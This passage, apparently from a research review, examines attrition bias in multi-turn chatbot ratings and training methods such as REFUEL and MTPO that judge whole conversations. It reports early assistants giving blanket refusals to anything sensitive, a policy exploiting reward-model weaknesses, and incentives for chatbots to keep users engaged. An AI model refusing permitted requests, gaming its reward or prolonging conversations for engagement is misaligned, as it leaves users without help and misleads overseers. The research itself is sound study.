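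The probabilities multiply from turn to turn, so the weights grow. By the fourth turn they are 1.95 and 15.6, and the 32 dissatisfied people who remain account for half of the estimate. The 288 people left then give only about as much precision as 114 equally weighted people would. Su, Seaman and Yiu (2022) describe a partial remedy in *Sensitivity analysis for calibrated inverse probability-of-censoring weighted estimators under non-ignorable dropout*. They choose weights that directly make the recorded characteristics of those who stayed match those of the full group. This makes the estimate more stable, but it can't balance characteristics that weren't recorded.

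If the website did not collect opening ratings, the analyst knows only that 600 of 1,000 people stayed. Each person who stayed gets the same weight of 1.67, so the mean stays at 66.7.

Recording an imperfect clue to people's satisfaction can leave most of the bias in place. Suppose the website labels people as satisfied or dissatisfied based on their messages, with 80% accuracy for both groups. Of the 500 people labeled satisfied, 360 stay, with a mean rating of 75.6. Of the 500 labeled dissatisfied, 240 stay, with a mean of 53.3. Weighting the two labeled groups equally gives a mean of 64.4, which removes only a third of the bias.

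An analyst can't tell from the ratings alone which of these situations applies. Su and colleagues call the assumption behind the weights unverifiable, and *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) also says it can't be tested.

### Bounds and what-if calculations

An analyst who doesn't trust that assumption can still calculate the range in which the true mean must lie. In the example, the 600 people who stayed gave a mean rating of 66.7. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overall mean would be 40 if all 400 people who left would have given 0, and 80 if they would all have given 100. This range is wide because 40% of the ratings are missing, and collecting more data with the same attrition would not narrow it. Assuming that nobody who left would have rated the model below 40 or above 80 narrows the range to between 56 and 72.

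A what-if calculation uses a series of guesses instead of the worst case. If the people who left would have scored the model d points lower on average than those who stayed, the overall mean is 66.7 − 0.4 × d. In the example, d is actually 16.7, which gives a mean of 60, but the analyst can't know the value of d. *Estimation of regression models for the mean of repeated outcomes* (Vansteelandt, Rotnitzky and Robins, 2007) turns this idea into a general method for repeated measurements. The models include a term for how strongly an outcome is related to its own chance of being missing, after adjusting for the recorded data. The data can't determine that term, so the analyst has to try a range of values.

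This is often enough to settle a practical question. Suppose a rival model has a reliable mean of 62. The first model is still better unless the people who left would have rated it at least 11.7 points lower than those who stayed. People may disagree about whether a gap that large is plausible, but their disagreement is now about one number.

### Other reasons for a missing judgement

Judgements are lost when people leave a conversation, but also when they finish it without voting. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) notes that in deployed systems, often fewer than a few percent of interactions get any feedback, and that dissatisfied users are overrepresented. Suppose 800 of 1,000 replies are good, and people react to 2% of good replies and 5% of bad ones. They would give 16 positive reactions and 10 negative ones, so 62% of the reactions would be positive although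 80% of the replies were good.

The correction proposed there groups interactions by topic, computes the share of positive feedback within each topic, and weights each topic by its share of all interactions. It works when people vote more often on some topics than on others, as long as the quality of a reply doesn't affect whether people vote on it within a topic. If people are more likely to vote on bad replies than good ones in every topic, the estimate in the example stays at 62%.

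Some people give feedback in the chat itself, for example by complaining about the last answer. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted such remarks from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Conversations containing this feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for the whole dataset. Part of this difference is inevitable, because commenting on a reply requires a second turn and longer conversations offer more chances to comment. People who leave after a single bad answer never give this kind of feedback.

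People also leave studies, often for reasons that have little to do with the model. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked people to talk aloud with GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, 254 (29.2%) were missing from the final analysis. Most of them can't have left because of anything the model said, since 107 never opened the voice application and another 92 opened it without having a conversation. The remaining fifth or so talked to the model for 3.2 minutes on average.

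Finally, the designer may end the conversation. Frantzi and colleagues capped theirs at 12 minutes, and the mean was 10.4, so the cap probably cut many of them short. A cap hides how long people would have gone on, but it doesn't select for satisfied or dissatisfied people among those who reach it. The designer can also set a minimum length, which keeps people from leaving early. If everyone in the worked example has to stay for two turns, the second-turn mean is the correct 60, and attrition starts to distort the ratings only at the third. But people who already have their answer must then invent a follow-up question, and may judge the reply carelessly.

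### When two models lose different people

Attrition can bias a ranking even when people are randomly assigned to models. Suppose models A and B are equally good and each get 1,000 people like those in the worked example. Model A ends each reply with a friendly question, and 80% of people continue whether they are satisfied or not. With model B, 80% of the satisfied people continue but only 40% of the others. The second-turn mean is 60 for A and 66.7 for B, because more of B's dissatisfied users left after the first turn.

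Lee's trimming method (2009) puts bounds on such a comparison. It assumes that anyone who stays with B would also have stayed with A. A kept 800 people and B kept 600, so 200 of A's people, or a quarter, would have left if they had talked to B. The analyst doesn't know which 200, so they calculate A's mean first without its 200 lowest ratings, which gives 66.7, and then without its 200 highest, which gives 53.3. For people who would stay with either model, B's lead is therefore between 0 and 13.3 points, a range that includes the true difference of zero.

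Equal attrition doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If A loses 60% of the satisfied people and 20% of the others, while B loses 20% of the satisfied people and 60% of the others, both lose 400 people. The means among those who remain are 53.3 and 66.7, so two equally good models appear 13.3 points apart. *The Online Laboratory* (2010), a guide to running experiments online, warns about this possibility. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2022), in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, give an example from education. A remedial maths programme may keep weak students from dropping out, while the larger classes lead the parents of strong students to move them to private schools. Without the programme, the weak students leave and the strong ones stay. The same number of students may leave in both cases, even though different kinds of students remain.

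Even if the same kinds of people leave both models, the comparison describes only those who remain. If model B is better for patient people and model A for impatient ones, and the impatient people leave both models early, the later turns will correctly show that patient people prefer B, but not which model is better overall.

Conversely, unequal attrition can be harmless. If B loses more people than A only because connections to its website are slower, both means may still be right. Ghanem and colleagues prove that equal attrition rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison.

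### What a test can detect

Despite this, the usual check is to test whether attrition rates differ between groups. Ghanem and colleagues reviewed 96 field experiments in economics and found that 79% reported such a test. In the study by Frantzi and colleagues, three groups talked to the model under different instructions, and a control group only recorded their own views. Attrition did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.064). From this and the evidence of technical problems, the researchers concluded that attrition was largely random.

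The logs make that conclusion plausible, but the test adds little support. A p-value of 0.064 means that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 6% of the time, which is hardly evidence that the rates were equal. The reported test statistic implies that the attrition rates of the four groups had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, compared with the 3 or so that chance alone would typically produce. The test makes very large differences unlikely but can't rule out moderate ones.

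Even moderate differences in attrition between groups can make it unclear whether a treatment had an effect. *Good Question!* (2026) reports a field experiment in which some of 33,600 online questions received one upvote, others two and the rest none. Over four weeks, attrition was 32.8% in the control group, 31.5% with one upvote and 28.5% with two, mainly because people deleted their questions. With so many questions, these differences were highly significant (p < 0.001). Lee's method required trimming 6% of the group with two upvotes, and the resulting bounds on the effect included zero for all three outcomes. For one upvote, where attrition was closer to that of the control group, the lower bound on the effect was still positive.

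Ghanem and colleagues recommend a better test, which uses a measurement from before the experiment to compare the people who stayed and those who left. If those who stayed look alike in both groups, and those who left also look alike in both groups, the comparison is probably valid for the people who stayed. If all four sets of people look alike, it is probably valid for everyone. This test and a simple comparison of attrition rates can give different results on the same data. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* examines household assets in the evaluation of Progresa, a Mexican welfare programme. The attrition rates did not differ significantly (2.6 percentage points, p = 0.117), but the recommended test rejected validity for the full study population, though not for those who stayed.

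Frantzi and colleagues asked people for their opinion before the conversation, so their design allows this kind of test. Passing it would not prove that attrition was harmless, because the earlier measurement may miss differences that affect later ratings. For example, if patience affects only how people rate long conversations, patient and impatient people will look alike in the earlier measurement.

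The test is harder to apply to a ranking of chat models because the first rating usually comes after the model's first reply and already reflects its quality. The starting measurement has to be something the model could not have influenced, such as the person's opening message or their rating of a standard reply shown to everyone.

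## Whether the best next reply makes the best conversation

Even if nobody left early, a reply that people like could still lead to a worse conversation. Treating a conversation as a series of decisions with a result at the end helps show how large this problem can get.

### A conversation as a series of decisions

The standard formal model for this is the Markov decision process. In the version that Gao and colleagues use for conversations, it has four parts:

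- The state is the history.
- The action is the model's reply.
- The transition is the person's next message, which is partly random and follows the probability T from the earlier formula. The new state is the old history followed by the reply and this message.
- The reward is a number for the complete conversation, for example 1 if the person solved their problem and 0 if they didn't.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This condition is easy to satisfy here because the state contains the whole conversation.

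The central quantity is the Q-value of a reply:

Q(h, a) = the expected final reward if the model gives reply a after history h and then follows its current policy to the end

Ordinary RLHF treats each turn as a complete task that ends when the model's reply is scored, so it ignores everything after the reply. This works if the reply with the highest score also has the highest Q-value.

### A popular reply with a lower Q-value

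Suppose someone asks an ambiguous question, and the model can either answer it directly or ask what they mean. When people see both replies, 70% prefer the direct answer. But the direct answer solves the problem 50% of the time, while the clarifying question leads to a solution 80% of the time, so their Q-values are 0.5 and 0.8.

A reward model trained on these choices will score the direct answer higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. More data won't change this difference, since it correctly reflects what people chose.

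Training then makes the model less useful. If the model initially gives each reply half of the time, it solves 65% of problems. The ideal policy under the usual RLHF penalty multiplies each reply's initial probability by exp(score / β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 1, the trained model answers directly 70% of the time and solves 59% of problems. With β = 0.5, it answers directly 84% of the time and solves 55%.

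The raters' choice is understandable, because they can see what the direct answer offers, while the benefit of the question depends on a reply that doesn't exist yet. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of case to argue that raters can't tell which action is better without seeing how the conversation continues.

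Q-values also depend on what people and the model do later. If three in eight people leave when the model asks a question, and their problems stay unsolved, the success rate of asking falls from 80% to 50% and asking loses its advantage. The same happens if the model makes poor use of what people tell it. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (Su and Healey, 2026) reports this weakness on a question-answering benchmark. Fine-tuning quickly taught a model when to ask, but its final answers remained much less accurate, even when it had correctly decided whether to ask.

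An extra turn also takes the person's time. If that time is worth 0.3 of a solved problem, the question in the example is no better than the direct answer. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, makes deductions for such burdens on the user, and this changes which models look good. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, often identified what the user meant but earned a low reward because of its deductions.

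### Judging a reply one turn later

The simplest remedy is to let people see what a reply leads to before they choose. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that conventional labelling is why chat models so often guess at one meaning of an ambiguous question. In their procedure, annotators answer each candidate clarifying question and read the model's next reply. They then choose the candidate that led to the answer they wanted, or the direct answer if there is a tie.

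They tested the idea with simulated annotators based on the different answers that real annotators had given to the same questions. They used DPO to train three small models to ask better questions. One version ranked the candidate questions by how many simulated users got the right answer in the end. Another used an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences. The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of expected answers a system finds with the share of its answers that are right.

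| Model | Before preference training | Ranked by single-turn reward model | Ranked by later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by the later result was better by 4 to 6 points. However, that ranking also used the correct answers, which the reward model never had, so the gain may not come entirely from waiting a turn. The simulated users also knew the answer they were looking for. The researchers counted a case as a failure if a user's message contained that answer, but a message could still hint at it. Such hints might partly explain why asking clarifying questions improved results even for questions with only one meaning. Zhang and colleagues think clarifying questions can help a model recall the correct answer.

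They also trained models to choose between asking and answering, as in the worked example. Training on preferences based on later results led the Llama 2 model to respond to 56% of questions by asking one of its own, up from 12%, and raised its F1 score from 21.3 to 24.3.

### Two continuations from one history

Waiting one turn to judge a reply misses effects that appear later. Gao and colleagues developed a training method, REFUEL, that accounts for the rest of the conversation. It also addresses a problem with the usual way of training on recorded conversations.

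Developers often train a model only on the last reply in a conversation and treat everything before it as fixed input. But another model, or an older version of the same one, wrote the earlier replies. Once deployed, the new model writes them itself, so the conversation histories differ from those in its training data. This mismatch, called covariate shift, can grow during a conversation, because a history unlike the training data can lead to a reply that makes the next history even less like it.

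REFUEL avoids the mismatch by training on conversation histories that the current policy generates. After each round of training, the updated policy generates new conversations for the next.

The method also needs to know how good each reply was, although the reward arrives only at the end. It makes use of the fact that a language model can restart from any point, since a history is just text. The policy writes two replies, a and b, to the same history h. The policy and the user then finish both conversations, and a reward model scores the results, R_a and R_b. By the definition of the Q-value, the average of R_a is Q(h, a) and the average of R_b is Q(h, b). So the average difference is

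E[R_a − R_b] = Q(h, a) − Q(h, b)

One pair of conversations therefore gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. In the worked example, the clarifying question succeeds and the direct answer fails in 40% of pairs, the reverse happens in 10%, and the rest are ties. The mean difference is the correct 0.3, but the standard deviation is 0.64. Estimating the difference to within 0.13 would take about 100 pairs.

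The remaining step turns these differences into a training target. If a policy should earn as much reward as possible without moving too far from its old version, the best update is

π_new(a | h) = π_old(a | h) × exp(η × Q(h, a)) / Z(h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability of reply a after history h, η sets how far the policy may move, and Z(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(h) in practice, because it is a sum over all possible replies. But it is the same for both replies to a history, so it cancels when the logarithms are subtracted:

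(1/η) × [ln(π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h)) − ln(π_new(b | h) / π_old(b | h))] = Q(h, a) − Q(h, b)

REFUEL replaces the right-hand side with the observed R_a − R_b and trains the policy to minimise the squared difference between the two sides. The best fit under squared error is the average, so random variation between individual conversations averages out over many pairs. Other methods train a second large network to estimate Q-values, which takes much more memory.

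In the worked example with η = 1, each round multiplies the odds of asking the question by exp(0.3) = 1.35. A model that starts at 50% would ask 57% of the time after one round and 95% after ten, if the Q-values stayed the same. Training on people's immediate choices would have made the model ask less often.

DPO can't do this without changes. An earlier analysis concluded that DPO implicitly learns Q-values, but Gao and colleagues point out that that analysis assumes an action fully determines the next state. The assumption holds while a model adds words to its own reply, but the reply doesn't fully determine what a person says next.

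### Results by turn

Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for conversations of up to five turns. They compared REFUEL with variants that lacked one or both of its features, and GPT-4 judged each against the starting model in 500 test conversations. The four variants below use the same kind of regression loss, and the figures are their win rates in per cent.

| Earlier replies come from | Training optimises | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Mean |
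|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data | Last reply | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Current policy | Last reply | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Existing data | Rest of conversation | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Current policy | Rest of conversation (REFUEL) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Each feature raised the mean win rate by about 2.7 points, and both together raised it by 5.1. The benefit came late in the conversation. At the opening turn, REFUEL was 4.8 points behind the simplest variant, as expected if it gave up some immediate appeal for later success. But each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so that difference could be chance.

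The averages are more convincing because the pattern appeared with two other training algorithms, one of them DPO. Optimising for the rest of the conversation improved their mean win rates by 1.1 and 5.9 points, and using the current policy's own histories improved them by 2.0 and 3.7 points. So a good part of REFUEL's advantage comes from fixing covariate shift, which would be worth doing even if the best next reply always made the best conversation.

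A much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, had a win rate of 70.4% at the first turn but 55.4% at the fifth. The small model trained with REFUEL slightly outperformed it at the fourth and fifth turns.

No people took part in these conversations. The 70-billion-parameter model played the user, another model supplied the rewards and GPT-4 judged the results. If real users react differently from the simulated one, the Q-values will differ too.

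In a second test, the user's messages came from existing datasets and stayed the same whatever the model replied. REFUEL again had the highest win rate, at 79.6% on one dataset and 82.8% on another. But on the first dataset, optimising the rest of the conversation from existing histories had a win rate of only 34.4%, compared with 70.4% for optimising only the last reply, so planning ahead evidently does not reliably improve results on its own.

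### Comparing complete conversations

Comparing complete conversations can show whether a history was a good one to reach, unlike comparing replies to the same history. Lang and colleagues give the example of a car seller who asks for a very high price. This may look like a mistake at that turn, but it can be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

Their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), has the current policy hold two complete conversations from the same starting point. A preference model estimates the probability that a judge would prefer one to the other, and this probability is the final reward. The method then estimates how each reply changed that probability and shifts the policy towards replies that raised it, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. To be reinforced, a reply has to lead to conversations that do well against all of the policy's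 conversations, including those that diverged at the first turn.

MTPO doesn't need to score each conversation. This matters if preferences run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce that. There may then be no policy that beats all others, so MTPO looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half of the time. Lang and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to this equilibrium, with the penalty included, in problems small enough to list every state.

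For their main experiment, they built an environment called Education Dialogue. One language model plays a teacher explaining a topic, and another plays a student who learns best in a particular way, such as through discussion or hands-on activities. The teacher isn't told how the student learns best. Another model, Gemini Ultra, reads two complete lessons and picks the better one according to a description of good teaching.

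The main baseline used per-turn judgements. A model compared two possible replies by the teacher and estimated which would be better for the whole conversation, as human raters often have to do. Gemini Ultra preferred MTPO's lessons to the baseline's in 72% of comparisons when the models had 770 million parameters, and in about 94% when they had 3 billion.

Those margins combine two changes, because MTPO also uses a different training algorithm. A fairer comparison is between the per-turn baseline and ordinary RLHF trained on whole-conversation judgements. Gemini Ultra rated the whole-conversation version better in 55% of comparisons using the smaller models and 82% using the larger ones. So whole-conversation judgements helped even without the new algorithm, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

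Another baseline continued the lesson after each of the two replies before judging them, much as REFUEL does. In a wider set of comparisons with a smaller judge, it did no better than the main baseline, which guesses the consequences, and won 48.5% of comparisons against it. Lang and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a reply's estimated value goes out of date as the policy changes during training. REFUEL reduces this problem by holding new conversations after each round.

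The test favours whole-conversation training to some extent, because Gemini Ultra both produced the training labels for those methods and later evaluated them, using the same criteria. Lang and colleagues say their goal was to match that model's preferences rather than a person's. A second experiment used a more objective measure, the price a simulated car dealer obtained. MTPO was trained only on preferences between conversations, but its average reward of 57.1 was close to the 58.4 of a method trained on the prices.

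### Which turn deserves the credit

A judgment of a whole conversation doesn't show which reply was responsible for it. This is called the credit assignment problem, and much of the recent work on it concerns emotional support, where the right reply may be uncomfortable at first. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) notes that the effect of a clarification or suggestion may become visible only several turns later.

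A developer could compare two continuations at every turn, but each would then need two continuations of its own at the next turn. *MICA* (2026) rejects this approach because the number of conversations grows exponentially, reaching 1,024 after ten turns. REFUEL reduces the computation by testing only one randomly chosen turn per conversation. *MICA* instead credits each reply with its immediate score and the scores that follow, without trying to match the conversation histories exactly.

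*EIBench* (2026) gets more information from its simulated user. After every reply, the simulator updates a record of the user's emotions and willingness to engage, and each turn gets credit for the improvement. This can bring back the problem of favoring the best immediate reply over the best conversation. Suppose a question lowers the user's mood by 1 point but makes possible a reply that raises it by 3. If each turn gets credit only for its own change, the question scores -1. If it also gets credit for later changes, it scores +2. *EIBench* uses the per-turn credit only in training and evaluates models by the final outcome.

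Optimizing for the whole conversation doesn't fix a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong things. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy over full conversations with a simulated user, using the average reward-model score of its replies. The policy exploited some of the same weaknesses in the reward model as in single-turn training, such as higher scores for replies that ask several questions. A developer who wants more clarifying questions could easily get replies that ask several at once instead.

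### What people mean by a preference

In the worked example, most people preferred the reply with the lower Q-value, but people may sometimes look ahead when they choose. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, compare two accounts of how people judge short sequences of behaviour. The usual account is that people add up the reward collected during the sequence. The other is that they judge the sequence by its regret, which is how far the choices in it fell short of the best available ones.

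In their example, a walker loses one point per step until reaching a goal. Two walkers start from the same place, and one takes two steps towards the goal while the other takes two steps away from it. Both have lost two points, so the usual account predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either walk. But the walker who went the wrong way has four more steps to go than the other, so that walk has a regret of 4 and the other has a regret of 0. The regret account predicts that 98% of people prefer the walk towards the goal, which seems much more plausible. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that the regret account fitted a set of human preferences better than the usual one.

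On the regret account, a reward model learns something other than reward. It learns the advantage of a reply:

A(h, a) = Q\*(h, a) − V\*(h)

The stars mean that every later choice is the best possible. V\*(h) is the Q-value of the best reply, so the best reply has an advantage of 0 and every other reply has a negative advantage. If the success rates in the worked example assume the best later replies, the clarifying question has an advantage of 0 and the direct answer has an advantage of −0.3. People who judged by advantage would choose the question more than half the time.

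If people judge replies by advantage, then picking the highest-scoring reply at every turn also produces the best conversation, which is a serious defence of per-turn comparisons. Knox and colleagues think that assuming people judge this way also makes better sense of standard practice, in which developers train chat models as if later turns didn't matter and never explain why.

However, it requires people to foresee the consequences of a reply. Foreseeing what a clarifying question will achieve is much harder than seeing that a walker is heading away from a goal. People would also have to judge the model's actual abilities. The advantage assumes ideal later replies, so a question could have the highest advantage and still be a poor choice for a model that won't use the answer well.

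Confusing advantage with reward can also teach a model to make conversations too long or too short. Suppose a developer trains the model to maximise the sum of the learned scores over a conversation. With the exact advantages this does no harm, because the best reply scores 0 at every turn, so length doesn't affect the total. But comparisons don't determine where zero is. If the best replies happen to score +0.5, a ten-turn conversation totals 5 points and a two-turn conversation totals 1, so the model learns to keep people talking. If they score −0.5, it learns to end the conversation as soon as it can.

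Knox and colleagues tested this in small simulated grid worlds with artificial preferences. Over 1,080 training runs, they could largely predict when adding up the scores would do better or worse than choosing the best-scoring action at each step. The outcome depended on whether a learner could collect a positive total by looping, and whether the best policy was to end the task or continue. Part of the remedy was to include some steps after the end of the task in the comparisons, which moved the best scores closer to 0. They warn that this doesn't remove the bias completely.

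Training on the average score per reply, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, should also remove the effect of a constant offset, because a constant raises the average by the same amount however long the conversation is. Averaging wouldn't help if the offset varied between histories.

A chatbot can keep people talking for reasons other than this error. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve people's well-being, attributes this to preference labels from single sessions, which favour agreement and reassurance over replies that help in the long run, and to companies' interest in keeping users engaged. The paper offers an argument about incentives rather than a measurement, but it describes the same gap between a reply's immediate appeal and its Q-value.

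### Why longer conversations may add little to ordinary training

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found little sign that multi-turn data produces clearly better models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on preference pairs that followed either a single message or a longer conversation, using a language model to score the replies. The multi-turn data raised the score on the second turn of MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, by 0.7, but did not improve results on single-turn tests.

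Whether that 0.7 gain is small depends on the scale. It would be considerable on MT-Bench's own scale, which runs up to 10, since the study's full set of improvements raised the model's overall score from 6.38 to 7.23. But it would be tiny on the 100-point scale to which the study also converts scores for averaging. He and colleagues call the gain marginal, which fits the 100-point scale better.

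Either way, *AIR* is weak evidence against planning ahead, because its multi-turn examples compared only the next reply, after histories taken from existing conversations. This setup resembles the variant that did worst of the four in the table of REFUEL results. The finding suggests that developers can't expect much from adding longer histories to ordinary training, but it doesn't show what they would gain from judging replies by their consequences.

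The available data make it harder to find out whether the best next reply makes the best conversation. *MUSIC* (2025) observes that most pairs in widely used preference datasets are either single-turn or differ only in the final reply. A reward model trained on these pairs can learn little from them about what makes a whole conversation good. *MUSIC* therefore generates additional pairs of conversations whose quality differs over several turns.

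The choice of tests matters too, and He and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks do little to test multi-turn ability. *TurnWise* (2026) tries to measure this ability separately from general ability by comparing a model's reply at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single message. If the reply in the conversation wins less than half the time, the model is handling the conversation badly, however good its replies are otherwise.

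## What datasets collected turn by turn show

Two public datasets, one from Anthropic and the other PRISM, contain people's judgements from every turn of live conversations. They were collected under different continuation rules, and both show how much the rule determines what people can compare after the first turn.

### Two opposite rules in one project

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic gathered preferences for an early chat assistant. Crowdworkers typed a message, read two possible replies and picked one, and the conversation continued with their pick. In the helpfulness version of the task, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness version, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, for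 example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Attacking a model to find its weaknesses is known as red-teaming.

Every conversation continued with the reply that was picked, even though training treated the picked reply as the worse one in harmlessness conversations and the better one in helpfulness conversations. Bai and colleagues describe the helpfulness conversations as going "up" in desirability and the harmlessness conversations as going "down".

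Anthropic's base set contains about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, which implies roughly 21,000 conversations, with about three-quarters of the comparisons coming after the opening turn. These estimates are rough, because *Llama 2* lists an average of 3.0 turns per dialogue for Anthropic's data. Anthropic later added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons using improved models, but only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons.

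Workers also marked how strongly they preferred the reply they picked, and Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest preference. This removes the label but leaves the picked reply in the conversation history for later turns, as with the near-ties that the Llama 3 developers discarded.

When the researchers first reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. If 20 people each contributed 3,000 comparisons, and any two comparisons by the same person had a correlation of just 0.01, the design effect would be 1 + 2,999 × 0.01 ≈ 31. The 60,000 comparisons would then give about as much information about people in general as 1,900 independent ones. Correlation among one person's comparisons may therefore matter more here than correlation within a conversation.

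### Blanket refusals

Early in the project, many of the assistants trained on both kinds of data gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues think this was partly due to how they collected the harmlessness data. A reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn, because the model only has to recognise a harmful request. A better reply would explain what is wrong with the request and perhaps try to talk the person out of it, which the researchers nicknamed "hostage negotiation". But workers always continued with the more harmful reply, so if one candidate was a thoughtful objection, the conversation continued without it. After a few turns, workers were often choosing between a bad reply and a worse one. Such comparisons can teach a model what to avoid, but they contain no examples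 of a sophisticated good reply.

The reward model's scores fit this account. The trained assistant's replies to red-teaming prompts scored near the top of the range found in the harmlessness comparisons, while its replies to helpfulness prompts scored well within the range of the helpfulness data. The assistant had learned about as much as it could from the harmlessness data but could still become more helpful.

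The safety data for *Llama 2* allow a rough estimate of how much the rule could have changed the histories. Both replies were safe in 47% of those comparisons, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred reply was safe in 18%. Continuing with the preferred reply would therefore add an unsafe reply to the history at 35% of turns, compared with 53% for continuing with the other reply. If turns were independent, 27% of conversations would reach the fourth turn without an unsafe reply under the first rule, and 10% under the second.

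So the rule matters, but most red-teaming conversations would go badly under either rule. The estimate is crude because the Llama 2 developers excluded comparisons in which the worker preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, and because their models were not Anthropic's. It also treats a curt refusal and a thoughtful objection as equally safe, although the diagnosis concerns the difference between them.

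Bai and colleagues recommend that anyone training a harmless chat model have users mainly pick replies that move the conversation in a better direction. However, in early versions of the task, workers had to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful reply, which confused some workers and often led to errors. Continuing with the worst reply also lets red-teamers explore how far a model will go, which was the original reason for asking them to do it.

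The researchers partly solved the problem in their existing assistants by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They did not change the harmlessness conversations, so the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness training was probably part of the cause.

### Other explanations for the refusals

A second Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), attributes the assistant's evasiveness mainly to crowdworkers' preference for evasive replies to harmful requests. If people judge only by harmlessness, a flat refusal will rarely be rated the worse reply. The paper mentions in a footnote that the practice of picking the more harmful reply may also have contributed.

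This explanation doesn't depend on having a conversation, because a reward model trained only on opening turns would also learn to favour refusals if workers judged them in the same way. The instructions also seem to have mattered. For the later paper, Anthropic told the workers who compared finished models to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness between the assistant trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data and one trained only for helpfulness was then much smaller than before. However, the company had also changed its pool of workers for these tests.

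The models that wrote the replies are another possible cause. About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons came from the project's first model, compared with 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. That model may rarely have written a sophisticated objection at any turn, in which case no continuation rule could have preserved one. But these shares describe the finished dataset, and the refusals appeared earlier, when there was less data of both kinds.

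*Constitutional AI* changed how replies were written and judged. A model trained only to be helpful first criticised its own answers to red-teaming prompts and rewrote them, following written principles. Anthropic trained a new model on the rewritten answers and had it write pairs of replies. Another model then used one of the written principles to pick the less harmful reply in each pair. These 182,831 AI judgements replaced the human harmlessness labels, while people still provided the helpfulness labels. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections.

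The histories changed much less. The prompts included 42,496 partial conversations in which people had tried to draw out harmful behaviour, and a model wrote about 140,000 more in imitation of them. The new assistant was trained on these histories without learning blanket refusals, so the histories alone probably didn't cause the problem. The original diagnosis could still hold in a narrower form, that the old data lacked good replies to conversations that had already gone badly. *Constitutional AI* supplied such replies, but it also changed the judge and the criteria, so it can't show which change stopped the blanket refusals.

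The older assistant could get stuck, refusing everything for the rest of a conversation after a single objectionable message, which suggests path dependence. Workers would normally have chosen a more harmful reply over a refusal, so a refusal could enter the history only when the alternative was no more harmful. The harmlessness data would then contain few examples of how to resume a conversation after refusing. But language models also tend to repeat the style of their earlier replies, which could produce the same behaviour.

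A sharper test would compare refusals at the opening turn with refusals at later turns. The continuation rule can't affect which replies workers compare at the opening turn, so if refusals were just as excessive at that point, the rule would be a poor explanation for most of them.

### Accuracy from turn to turn

Bai and colleagues measured how accurately their reward models predicted people's choices at each turn, using a large set of comparisons held out of training. The models were somewhat more accurate on the first exchange, and their accuracy was nearly constant after that. If every turn made people's choices noisier, or made conversations less familiar to the models, accuracy should have kept falling.

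This is evidence against a steady decline in data quality, at least over conversations of the usual length. The one drop might have a simple cause, such as longer histories being harder to interpret. The replies may also have become harder to tell apart. Anthropic's last reward model predicted 74% of choices between replies from the first model, but only 67% of choices between replies from the most recent models, whose replies were better on average.

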